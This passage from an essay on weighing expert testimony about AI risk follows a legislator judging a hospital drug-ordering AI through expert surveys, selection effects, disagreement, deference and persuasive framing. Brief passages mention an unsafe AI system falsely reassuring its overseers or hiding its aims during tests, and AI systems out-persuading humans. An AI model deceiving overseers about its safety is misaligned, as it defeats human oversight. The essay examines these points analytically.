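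The fifteen letters can favour either side, depending on how independently their writers worked. Suppose the first letter on each side multiplies the odds by 2 in that side's favour. The twelve supporters all work from the same test results, so each of their later letters multiplies the odds by only 1.05, and all twelve together multiply them by about 3.4. The three critics worked separately, so each of their letters counts in full, and together they multiply the odds against H by 8. Starting from 50%, her credence in H falls to about 30%, although the letters run four to one in its favour. If the supporters had worked separately and the critics had copied one another, the majority would deserve even more trust than its size alone would justify.

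Goldman mentions a reply by the philosopher John Pollock, who thinks people may presume that experts are independent until they have evidence to the contrary, and may therefore treat the number who agree as evidence. That seems fair for a field one knows nothing about, but the legislator knows who employs her witnesses, so she can't rely on the presumption for long.

An expert can be independent in Goldman's sense even if he learned a claim from someone else. He may examine that person's reasons, look for objections the person never considered, and accept the claim only after answering them. A specialist who learned the case for AI catastrophe from a single book can therefore still be independent of its author, as long as he would have noticed if the book had been wrong.

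The philosopher Zach Barnett proposes a test that an outsider may find easier to use, which is to ask whether one could have predicted, before consulting the experts, that they would reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared opinion deserves only as much weight as the opinion of one of them. Two calculators of the same model will give the same answer to a sum, so using the second doesn't test the design of the first. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective, and values both. Ten engineers from one graduate school might each reach a judgment alone and still all miss something a hospital pharmacist would see.

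### Followers who choose well

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he thinks an opinion that depends wholly on someone else's can sometimes add evidence. He thinks Goldman's formal argument against this depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he is unconvinced by Goldman's examples of a guru with slavish followers and a rumour that many people repeat.

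He could be right if, for example, the legislator doesn't know how good a judge X is. She thinks X is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 80% of the time, or a bad one, who is right only half the time. When X affirms H, her credence in H goes from 50% to 65%. Y knows nothing about AI and repeats whatever his chosen expert tells him, but he has some skill at choosing experts. He would follow a good judge 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. Learning that Y follows X raises her probability that X is a good judge from one half to two thirds, which raises her credence in H to 70%.

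This example is consistent with Goldman's formula, because Y meets its condition. Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right, since he is more likely to be following X at all if X is reliable. Someone's agreement with X can therefore be evidence even if he takes all his opinions from X. So Coady seems right about some followers, including people who repeat a rumour only when it comes from someone they have found reliable.

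A second follower with the same skill would raise her confidence to 74%, but even a million could only convince her that X is a good judge, and a good judge's word justifies only 80% confidence. The followers also have to choose separately. In what economists call an information cascade, people see what others chose and reasonably set aside their own information. If the first two diners in a street pick the same restaurant, the third may join them although a friend recommended the one opposite, and everyone after him may do the same, so that the restaurant fills up because of what two people knew. Coady draws on this research and ends with a qualified defence of counting experts.

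### What AI specialists share

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, echoed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Two days after Coxon's post, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine experts who had given such warnings and credited Coxon with prompting some of the warnings.

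Coxon may have prompted the others to speak without being the source of their opinions. Hubinger was already paid to study the problem and had presumably reached a view. So people who announced their views in succession may not have copied each other. Still, Coxon and Hubinger had the same employer and probably many of the same colleagues, and Coxon was partly reporting what those colleagues said in private. Counting both Coxon's report and the colleagues' own views therefore counts some people twice.

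A set of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has similar limits. According to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the twelve interviewees work or had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade concedes that the twelve are not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong, an interviewee from Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

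Many of the critics read the same internet forums, and a small number of donors fund much of their work. The designers' supporters have just as much in common. They may own shares in the same company and have trained in the same few university groups. If their confidence rests on one set of tests and the scoring software has a bug, all twelve supporters are wrong for the same reason.

People with shared training can still reach different views. Yann LeCun worked in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory early in his career, and the two now disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. Barnett's test suggests looking for opinions that nobody could have predicted. If a safety charity hires only people who already think AI is dangerous, the legislator could have predicted what its twelfth researcher would say. She would learn much more from a letter by the same charity saying that this particular design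 is safe, or from a letter against the design by one of the company's own engineers.

### Those who study a risk

The problem comes from people's choice of what to study as well as from hiring. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary will seldom spend a career studying it, so most of the people who know the most about a risk took it seriously before they knew much about it.

Suppose 1,000 computer scientists hear an argument that AI may destroy humanity, and 100 find it convincing. Sixty of those 100 go to work on the problem, as do 5 of the other 900. A survey of the new field will then find that 92% of its members believe the argument, although 90% of the scientists who heard it did not. The survey would be accurate, but its result would mostly reflect who chose to join the field.

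When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, about 15% accepted or leaned towards theism, but about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion did. As with the alignment terms in Field's survey, we can't tell from the percentages alone whether studying the subject changed people's minds or believers were more likely to choose it.

Audiences also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%. The average among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to several causes, including self-selection, a change in the wording, and more than two years of progress in AI.

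Selection can also make a group of experts more optimistic. People who expect a technology to do harm may refuse to build it, so a survey of its builders will miss them. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts in the United States, but 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. The experts may be better informed, or they may have entered AI because they were hopeful about it.

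People who changed their minds are more useful witnesses. If many researchers began as sceptics, studied alignment for some other reason and became worried, selection can't explain their worry. The same goes for people who entered the field afraid and were later reassured. But converts make good stories, which may be repeated more often, so the legislator would need to know how many people studied the subject without changing their minds.

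### What 1,580 researchers answered

People who publish machine-learning research are a less selected group on this question, since most took up the subject for other reasons. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times since 2016. The latest results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, though the answers date from December 2024.

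According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. Each respondent got one of three versions of this question. Across all three, 51% of the 1,489 who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These estimates include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

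The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If a tenth of those invited responded, and about half of them gave 10% or more, they make up only about 5% of everyone invited. The share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method using the 2023 edition, gives reasons to think the real bias is much smaller. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team paid respondents to give people without strong views a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Each respondent also got a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the answers were similar.

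The best of these checks looked at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents that year, so the headline figure was not produced by worried people with a strong interest in the subject. But the result also gives the figure less weight as expert opinion. If people who have barely considered a question give the same median as people who have studied it, study may have had little effect on the number. Some respondents may have repeated a round number they had heard from a colleague or read in an earlier edition of the survey.

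The wording of a question can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years between two such framings. The respondents are also not experts in forecasting, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 edition of the survey, acknowledges.

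According to Portfolio, the survey also probably under-represents researchers at the most advanced AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it draws its sample. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the survey's results, since someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

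AI Impacts treats its numbers as rough estimates that refute the idea that nobody in AI is worried, and they do refute it, even allowing for a large bias. They are also a reason for the legislator not to put the general risk from future AI at one in a million. But she can learn very little from them about the hospital system, which none of the 1,580 respondents had in mind.

The estimates also don't lead to a single policy. When respondents were asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development at the frontier. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, but comparing the two percentages can't establish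 that, because preferring a slower pace is different from favouring a halt.

### What a signature shows

Experts can put their names to a joint document without accepting every finding in it, although their names make it seem to promise more than a survey does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 specialists helped to write, reviews the research on the risks of general-purpose AI. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor. A contributor's name shows that they took part, and perhaps that they thought the process respectable.

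Experts who sign a public statement commit themselves to it, but the statement is often very general. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as some of those companies' critics. If a designer and a critic testifying before a legislator had both signed it, their signatures could not help her choose between them.

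She can treat a signature like any other testimony and ask how much more likely the person would have been to sign if this design were dangerous than if it were safe. Someone who signed before the design existed would have signed either way, so the ratio is 1 and the signature is not direct evidence about this design, though it can still affect her estimate indirectly. She had put the risk at 5% if the designers' argument is worthless, and that number was a guess about AI systems in general. Widespread concern among specialists is some reason not to lower that 5%, provided they did not sign just because famous people had.

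Dissenting opinions need the same treatment. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two specialists who were unpersuaded by the warnings of September 2026. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove them wrong. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that an AI system could get a deadly virus made. He compared the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model.

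Xing is speaking within his own field, and he gives a reason that other biologists can examine. The same report quotes Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI system tricking a person into doing the laboratory work. A skilled person would then be doing the work, though it would be no easier. Xing's objection also concerns only one route to catastrophe and does not change the likelihood of the others.

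Khlaaf's demand is reasonable, and the legislator can make the same demand of the designers. "This system will never cause a catastrophe" is about as hard to test in advance as "AI may kill everyone within ten years". But a claim that is hard to test may still be true, and the legislator may have to act before anyone can test it. Neither Khlaaf nor Xing was discussing a system that orders medicines for hospitals.

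### Disagreement between equals

The legislator also has her own opinions, and she has to decide how much weight to give them once she knows that other people disagree. Philosophers usually begin with a simpler case, in which neither person knows more than the other. For example, two equally careful pharmacists calculate a dose for the same patient, and one gets 43 milligrams while the other gets 45.

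Suppose two equally competent colleagues calculate a patient's dose, and one gets 43 while the other gets a different answer. On the equal-weight view, each should treat the other's answer as just as likely to be right as her own, at least until they have both checked. The first colleague's only evidence that the other made a mistake is her own calculation, which the disagreement calls into question. On the steadfast view, a person can sometimes keep her opinion after learning that an equal disagrees. If she worked out 43 correctly, the patient's weight and the dosing formula support that answer, and on this view she need not change it because her colleague misapplied the formula.

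The equal-weight view is more convincing in the pharmacists' case, since whoever made the mistake will feel just as sure as the other. But the view has limits. If the colleague had said 4,500 milligrams when the whole bottle held 500, she could reject his answer without relying on her own calculation.

Averaging can be the wrong way to combine expert opinions. Suppose two experts each start at 50% and each reach 80% after studying separate evidence. Their average is 80%, but each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, so together they support odds of 16:1, or about 94%. If they had both read the same report, 80% would be right. As Goldman's formula implies, anyone relying on the experts needs to know why they agree before deciding how much confidence their agreement justifies.

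Neither view was meant for someone who knows much less than the person she disagrees with. Giving her opinion on machine learning the same weight as a specialist's would overrate it, and a defender of the steadfast view can agree that she should defer. But she is the specialist on how many days' supply of a drug a hospital keeps, and the designers should defer to her on that.

### How modest to be, and towards whom

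In his 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, the physician Gregory Lewis argued that on most questions people should give hardly any weight to the view they themselves find most persuasive, and should instead adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts.

Lewis thinks of people as instruments for measuring how likely a claim is. Someone with one poor thermometer and access to a hundred good ones would not give the poor one special weight because it was hers. Nor should she adjust the experts' opinion for an argument they have already heard, because their opinion takes it into account and she would be counting it twice. Lewis also distrusts the usual excuses for making an exception of oneself. Being well informed does not set a person apart from the experts, who are well informed too. An argument that seems decisive to her is probably weaker than it looks if it is widely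 known and has not persuaded them. And if the experts are biased, she may be as well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book he published in the same year. He starts from the institutions that produce expert opinion. An amateur can't expect to know better than the market whether a large company's shares are too cheap, because anyone who did know would profit by buying them until the price rose. Central bank policy is different. Yudkowsky came to believe that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, which was costing the country enormous sums. Its officials would not have become rich by correcting the policy, and outsiders who saw the mistake could not profit by fixing it, so he saw no reason to presume that the bank was right. The bank later changed course, and he regards what followed as support for his view.

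He does not recommend distrusting every institution, and he expects that a person can seldom do better than all the available experts. He wants people to ask, case by case, whether anybody had both the knowledge and the incentive to get the answer right, and then to study the subject itself, make predictions and learn from the results. He thinks someone who spends more time wondering about her own competence than about Japanese monetary policy is focusing on the wrong thing.

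Yudkowsky followed economists who were already criticising the Bank of Japan's mistake, so he was choosing between experts. Lewis's reader has to choose too, because any expert consensus is the consensus of a particular group. For the risk from AI, that group might be machine-learning researchers, alignment researchers, professional forecasters, or engineers who investigate accidents. These groups may give quite different answers, and deciding which of them is competent requires some opinion about what the problem is like. If the legislator picks the group that agrees with her and then defers to it, she will look modest but will still be relying on her own opinion.

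She could reduce that danger by naming the relevant groups before she learns what they think and giving each some weight. Someone who thinks safety engineers and machine-learning researchers are equally relevant should not drop either group after seeing its estimate. She still has to choose the groups, but she can't choose them for their conclusions.

Yudkowsky's method is also easy to abuse, because almost anyone can invent a story about why opposing experts had bad incentives. Someone who applies it to the hospital system's designers, who would lose money if they found a fault, should also apply it to critics who would lose donations if they didn't. She should also notice where incentives favour finding faults. A rival company, for example, would have good reason to publicise a serious fault if it were allowed to examine the system.

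Lewis's advice suits her better for the technical premises. She can't follow the subject far enough to do what Yudkowsky recommends, and she has no record of successful predictions about AI. Even evidence that the experts are reasoning badly would not make her own judgement more reliable. A commenter in *false majorities*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, considers a case in which most experts agree on a conclusion but give contradictory arguments for it. He concedes that the experts may well be rationalising an intuition, but says this gives an outsider no reason to prefer her own intuition to theirs.

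### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Suppose the legislator has found a specialist she trusts. According to preemption, a view the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended, the specialist's opinion should replace the legislator's own reasons on the question. According to the total-evidence view, the legislator should add the specialist's opinion to her own reasons, and the opinion will usually outweigh them.

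If the specialist is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, the legislator is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 34% of cases. He will be right and she will be wrong in 27% of all cases, and she will be right and he will be wrong in 7%. He is therefore right in about 79% of their disagreements, and overruling him on a hunch would make her wrong more often. Preemption, the view that an expert's judgment should replace one's own, correctly implies that she should side with him every time. But it would also keep her 90% confident whether or not her own judgment matched his, when she should be only about 79% confident if they disagree and can be about 95% confident if they agree.

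The lower figure could matter if she would approve a safeguard only at 85% or above. That figure also depends on whether she judged independently. If her doubts came from a newspaper summary of objections that the specialist had already considered, they should hardly affect her confidence in him, which is Lewis's point about counting an argument twice.

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Benjamin Lange asked which of the two views should govern deference to AI systems. He accepts that some systems may qualify as authorities because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users. But he argues against preemption, in which a system's answers would replace the user's own reasons. Critics already complain that preemption makes people defer uncritically, entrenches whatever the authority believes, and cuts beliefs off from the evidence for them. Lange thinks these problems get worse with AI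 because users can't see how a system reached its answer, its authority grows as more people rely on it, and it may show none of the signs that help people notice when a human adviser doesn't know enough to answer.

Lange prefers the total-evidence view, on which the output of an AI system is one reason among others. People who keep using their own judgment are less likely to lose it, and they have a reason to go on supervising the system. The view also explains why someone should distrust a system that nobody has shown to be reliable. Lange admits that the view is demanding, since a tired nurse with forty orders to approve may not have time to form an opinion on each.

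People can also ask AI systems how dangerous AI is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, running each model five times and averaging its answers. The 10% in the title matches the median in the latest survey of researchers. These results shouldn't count as 241 further opinions, because developers train language models on large, overlapping collections of human writing, which may well include reports of the earlier surveys. On Barnett's test, much of the agreement was predictable, so the models may add almost nothing to the opinions of the people whose writing they were trained on.

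If the committee asked the hospital system whether it was safe, its answer would deserve even less weight. A safe system would probably say yes, but an unsafe one might too, either because its designers had trained it to reassure people or because it was pursuing a goal they did not intend. In that case, the likelihood ratio for a yes is close to 1. An AI system could help the committee more by pointing to something it can check for itself, such as a wrong figure for a hospital's stock of a drug.

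### Impressions and beliefs

Someone who defers to an expert, even carefully, will usually report the expert's opinion as her own, and her listeners may then count it as a second opinion.

Suppose four members of the committee discuss the chance that the system will cause a fatal shortage. Ann has studied the design and thinks it is 20%. Ben and Carla have not studied it, trust Ann, and also answer 20%. David has studied it separately and thinks it is 2%. The average of the four answers is 15.5%. But only two people have assessed the design, and the average of their assessments is 11%. If the committee's report then persuades a fifth person to answer 15.5%, Ann's opinion will count again.

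To prevent this, some people report two numbers. The first is their impression, which is what they would believe based only on the evidence and arguments they have assessed themselves. The second is their all-things-considered belief, which also takes other people's opinions into account. Lewis similarly distinguishes how things seem by one's own lights from what one concludes all things considered. Ann might report an impression of 20% and a belief of 11%, while Ben would report no impression, only a belief of 11%.

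The committee should combine its members' independent impressions, but each member should act on her overall belief, which takes the others' views into account. If Ann reported only her belief, 11%, David could not tell whether she had found a problem in the design or had averaged his opinion with somebody else's. Reporting impressions separately also lets an original thinker pursue an unpopular idea without claiming that it is probably true. It makes cascades less likely too, because the third diner would mention that a friend had recommended the other restaurant.

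Two people can have the same impression because they read the same misleading paper, so the committee would have to ask what each impression is based on. Nobody can perfectly separate their own impression from what they have absorbed from others. A researcher who has spent ten years among people who fear AI, or among people who build it, will find some arguments natural and others silly without remembering why. Members can record an impression more easily before hearing anyone else's than they can reconstruct it afterwards, so the chair could ask each member for a number for their impression and a sentence of reasons before the discussion starts. Members who have not studied the design could leave the number blank.

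## Why an appealing vision persuades

Even a committee member who forms an opinion alone may be swayed more by how attractively the designers presented their system than by evidence that it works. An appealing vision is a picture of a system, or of the future, that attracts people regardless of the evidence that it will work. A listener can check for this by imagining that the evidence had turned out worse. If she would like the picture just as much, her liking it is not evidence about whether the system works.

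The designers offer the legislator hope, because under their plan no patient would go without a drug that another hospital had in stock. The plan is also elegant, since it would replace forty separate safeguards with the single principle that the system asks a human whenever it is unsure. The critics appeal to fear. They describe a night when the system sends the country's insulin to the wrong places, and the legislator will probably remember that story longer than any statistic. Moral seriousness can help either side. A speaker who gave up a well-paid job to warn about AI, or to build medical systems, makes doubting him seem irresponsible. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere but only weak evidence that he is right.

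Some of this should affect her vote. If the system would save 2,000 lives a year, she has a reason to accept more risk, but no reason to think the risk is smaller. The most dramatic vision is also not always the most persuasive. Respondents in Field's survey found Russell's essay more convincing than a dramatic scenario about the near future.

### When the feeling of understanding ends inquiry

An elegant idea is hard to resist because it makes people feel that they understand. Nguyen (2021) explains in *The Seductions of Clarity* how this feeling can mislead people who are reasoning sensibly.

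Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough about something. Nguyen proposes that they often go by feeling, continuing while they are confused and stopping when they have a sense of clarity. This saves time only if the sense of clarity is easier to get than full understanding, so a person can have it without understanding the matter. Anyone who can produce that feeling in a listener can therefore get her to stop inquiring before she finds the flaws in what she has heard.

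Someone who understands a subject can see how its facts connect, classify new cases, and explain them to others. A false system of thought can give its followers the same pleasant sense of ability. Its inventor has an advantage over honest competitors, because he can choose whatever feels clearest without having to fit the facts as they do. He only has to make the system convincing enough that people stop examining it.

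One of Nguyen's two main examples is the conspiracy theory. Someone who believes that a hidden elite controls the newspapers can explain any hostile article at once, and this ease makes the theory feel stronger. Visions of AI can work the same way. An optimist may treat good behaviour in tests as proof that a system is safe and bad behaviour as an early fault that can be fixed. A pessimist may see proof of danger when the system behaves badly, and a sign that it is hiding its aims when it behaves well. Either of them could be right, but if they can explain every possible test result, no test result can support their view.

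Nguyen's other example is numbers, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which reduces the quality of life in a country to a single score. Officials can easily compare and quote the score without thinking about the choices that went into it. The designers' figure of 1 in 10,000 is just as convenient. The legislator's committee could put it in a report next to the risk of dying in a plane crash, and nobody might ask how the designers arrived at it. The designers need not have meant to mislead anyone, since organisations have good reasons to use numbers. Nguyen remarks that even an excellent pastry shop is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily, and a useful number can likewise discourage people from asking how it was produced.

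False clarity does less harm where mistakes soon become obvious. If engineers have a bad theory of bridges, their bridges fall down. Nguyen worries more about moral questions and about scientific claims that laypeople can't check, which include most safety claims about AI.

He presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. As a remedy, he suggests that people learn to distrust ideas that are effortless and explain everything, as they have learned to distrust snacks that are too delicious. Applied crudely, this would favour witnesses who explain things badly over those who explain them well. The ease of an idea is a better reason to keep checking it than to disbelieve it. Suspicion may not always be enough, either. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues that the experience of something seeming clearly true can sometimes compel belief.

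### Feeling that one knows how something works

People can feel that they understand everyday objects better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure of a series of experiments on this, published in 2002 by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

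Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Psychologists call their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as the names of capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so a general tendency to overrate oneself can't fully explain it. Researchers have since found the illusion in children and in both expert and novice adults.

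According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. The legislator could easily do this at a demonstration. She orders insulin, overrides the system's choice, sees the order change on the screen, and goes home feeling she understands the design, when she has only learned how to use it. The designers may overrate their understanding too. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists are probably not immune to this error.

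Trying to explain how something works seems to be a good way to discover one's ignorance, but people may not change their opinions when they discover it. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Kling quotes the summary of a study in which Philip Fernbach and three colleagues asked people to explain in detail how political policies would work. Participants became less sure that they understood the policies and more moderate about them, whereas listing reasons for their preferences had no such effect. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the experiments in 2021, participants again reported understanding less, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

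### Bad explanations with technical additions

Technical detail can make a bad explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. The good explanations supplied a mechanism, while the bad ones restated the phenomenon. Some of each kind also mentioned findings about the brain that were irrelevant to their logic.

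The first experiment had 81 participants with no training in neuroscience. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the irrelevant findings made the bad explanations more satisfying to them, but not the good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience course reacted the same way, so a little training did not protect them. Later work by members of the same team suggested that neither the extra length nor the jargon was responsible. In that study, described in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, non-experts gave higher ratings to explanations that included neuroscience, while experts thought it made even the good explanations worse.

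Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor note in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* that researchers have replicated the original finding. However, *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* found little empirical support for the related idea that pictures of brains are especially persuasive.

The designers might say that their system will not hoard drugs because its anti-hoarding layer suppresses hoarding. This means only that the system doesn't hoard because something stops it. The explanation may still satisfy a listener. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also like explanations that add an empty label. None of these experiments tested claims about AI, so it is a plausible guess that computer science has the same effect as neuroscience.

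### How detail makes a story seem more likely

A vision usually comes with a story, and people tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, about 85% of the students chose the second. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

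The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Statistical training helped, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

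Knowing the subject did not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank how likely a patient with a given condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, was to have various symptoms. The physicians ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time. Later critics argued that some of these errors come from the way people interpret ordinary language. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the errors become much less common when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

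These criticisms have less force against their experiments on forecasts, in which each participant saw only one version. In 1982 they asked half of a group of 245 students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The average estimate was 2.2%. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. At a forecasting conference, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The average was 0.14% among those asked about the break alone and 0.47% among those asked about the break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

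The earthquake story may have told the students who read it something useful, since some of those asked only about a flood may not have thought of earthquakes. But anyone who learns of a new cause of floods should raise their estimate of the chance of a flood from any cause at least as much as their estimate for that particular cause. Similarly, if a critic describes in detail how the system could run a hospital out of insulin, the legislator may learn of a danger she had missed. She should then ask how likely a shortage is from any cause, not how convincing the story was. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurists add to their predictions. Readers can fairly apply this test both to stories in which AI cures every disease and to those in which it kills everyone.

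### Six assumptions at 90%

Suppose the hospital design works only if six assumptions hold:

1. The hospitals report their stocks accurately.
2. Training has given the system the intended goal.
3. The system behaves in a real shortage as it did in the tests.
4. No intruder can alter its orders.
5. Staff notice a bad order in time.
6. The override works when they use it.

If each of a plan's six steps is 90% likely to hold given that the earlier ones do, the probability that all six hold is 0.9^6, or about 53%. A listener who finds each step reassuring may be surprised that the plan is only slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that requires a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

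| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to a story of catastrophe. If a critic's scenario needs six things to go wrong in turn, and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the scenario is only 53% likely.

A sceptic can abuse this method, and Yudkowsky has called the result the multiple-stage fallacy. In one of his examples, from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each stage and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

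People are reluctant to call anything 99% certain, so a sceptic can make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting it into enough invented steps, without giving any step an unreasonable probability.

People can also understate the later probabilities, because they fail to imagine how much they would have learned from the earlier steps. The legislator might think there is an 80% chance that the designers are careful, in which case each assumption is 98% likely, and a 20% chance that they are careless, in which case each is 58% likely. Overall, each assumption is 90% likely before she learns anything. But the chance that all six hold is about 72%, not 53%, because carefulness would help with all of them. If the first five held, she would have good evidence that the designers were careful, and should think the sixth about 97% likely.

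The third mistake is to ignore other routes to the same result. If the override failed, hospitals might still have enough stock to last until someone repaired it. A 70% chance of this would raise the 53% to 57%.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples was a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would succeed. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger, jefftk (2016), replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and saw only one realistic route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and before calculating, he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He conceded that his first version had so many catch-all categories that they alone made failure 75% likely, and that it is hard to properly imagine having seen the earlier stages succeed. He still recommended the method,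 which businesses use with fair success to estimate how many website visitors will buy something.

Businesses can count how many visitors complete each step and correct their estimates, but nobody can do this for the first system of a new design. Even so, multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. The legislator can ask whether the designers accept the list of stages, add the probabilities of any other routes they name, and compare the result with a separate estimate of the overall probability. If the two differ widely, at least one of them is wrong.

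Critics can make the opposite mistake. Someone who lists ten independent ways for a design to fail, and gives each a 7% chance because going lower feels overconfident, will conclude that the design has a 52% chance of failing.

### When the persuader is an AI system

AI systems can now make an appealing case too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each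 group of persuaders moved opinion in this experiment and two later ones, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
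| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

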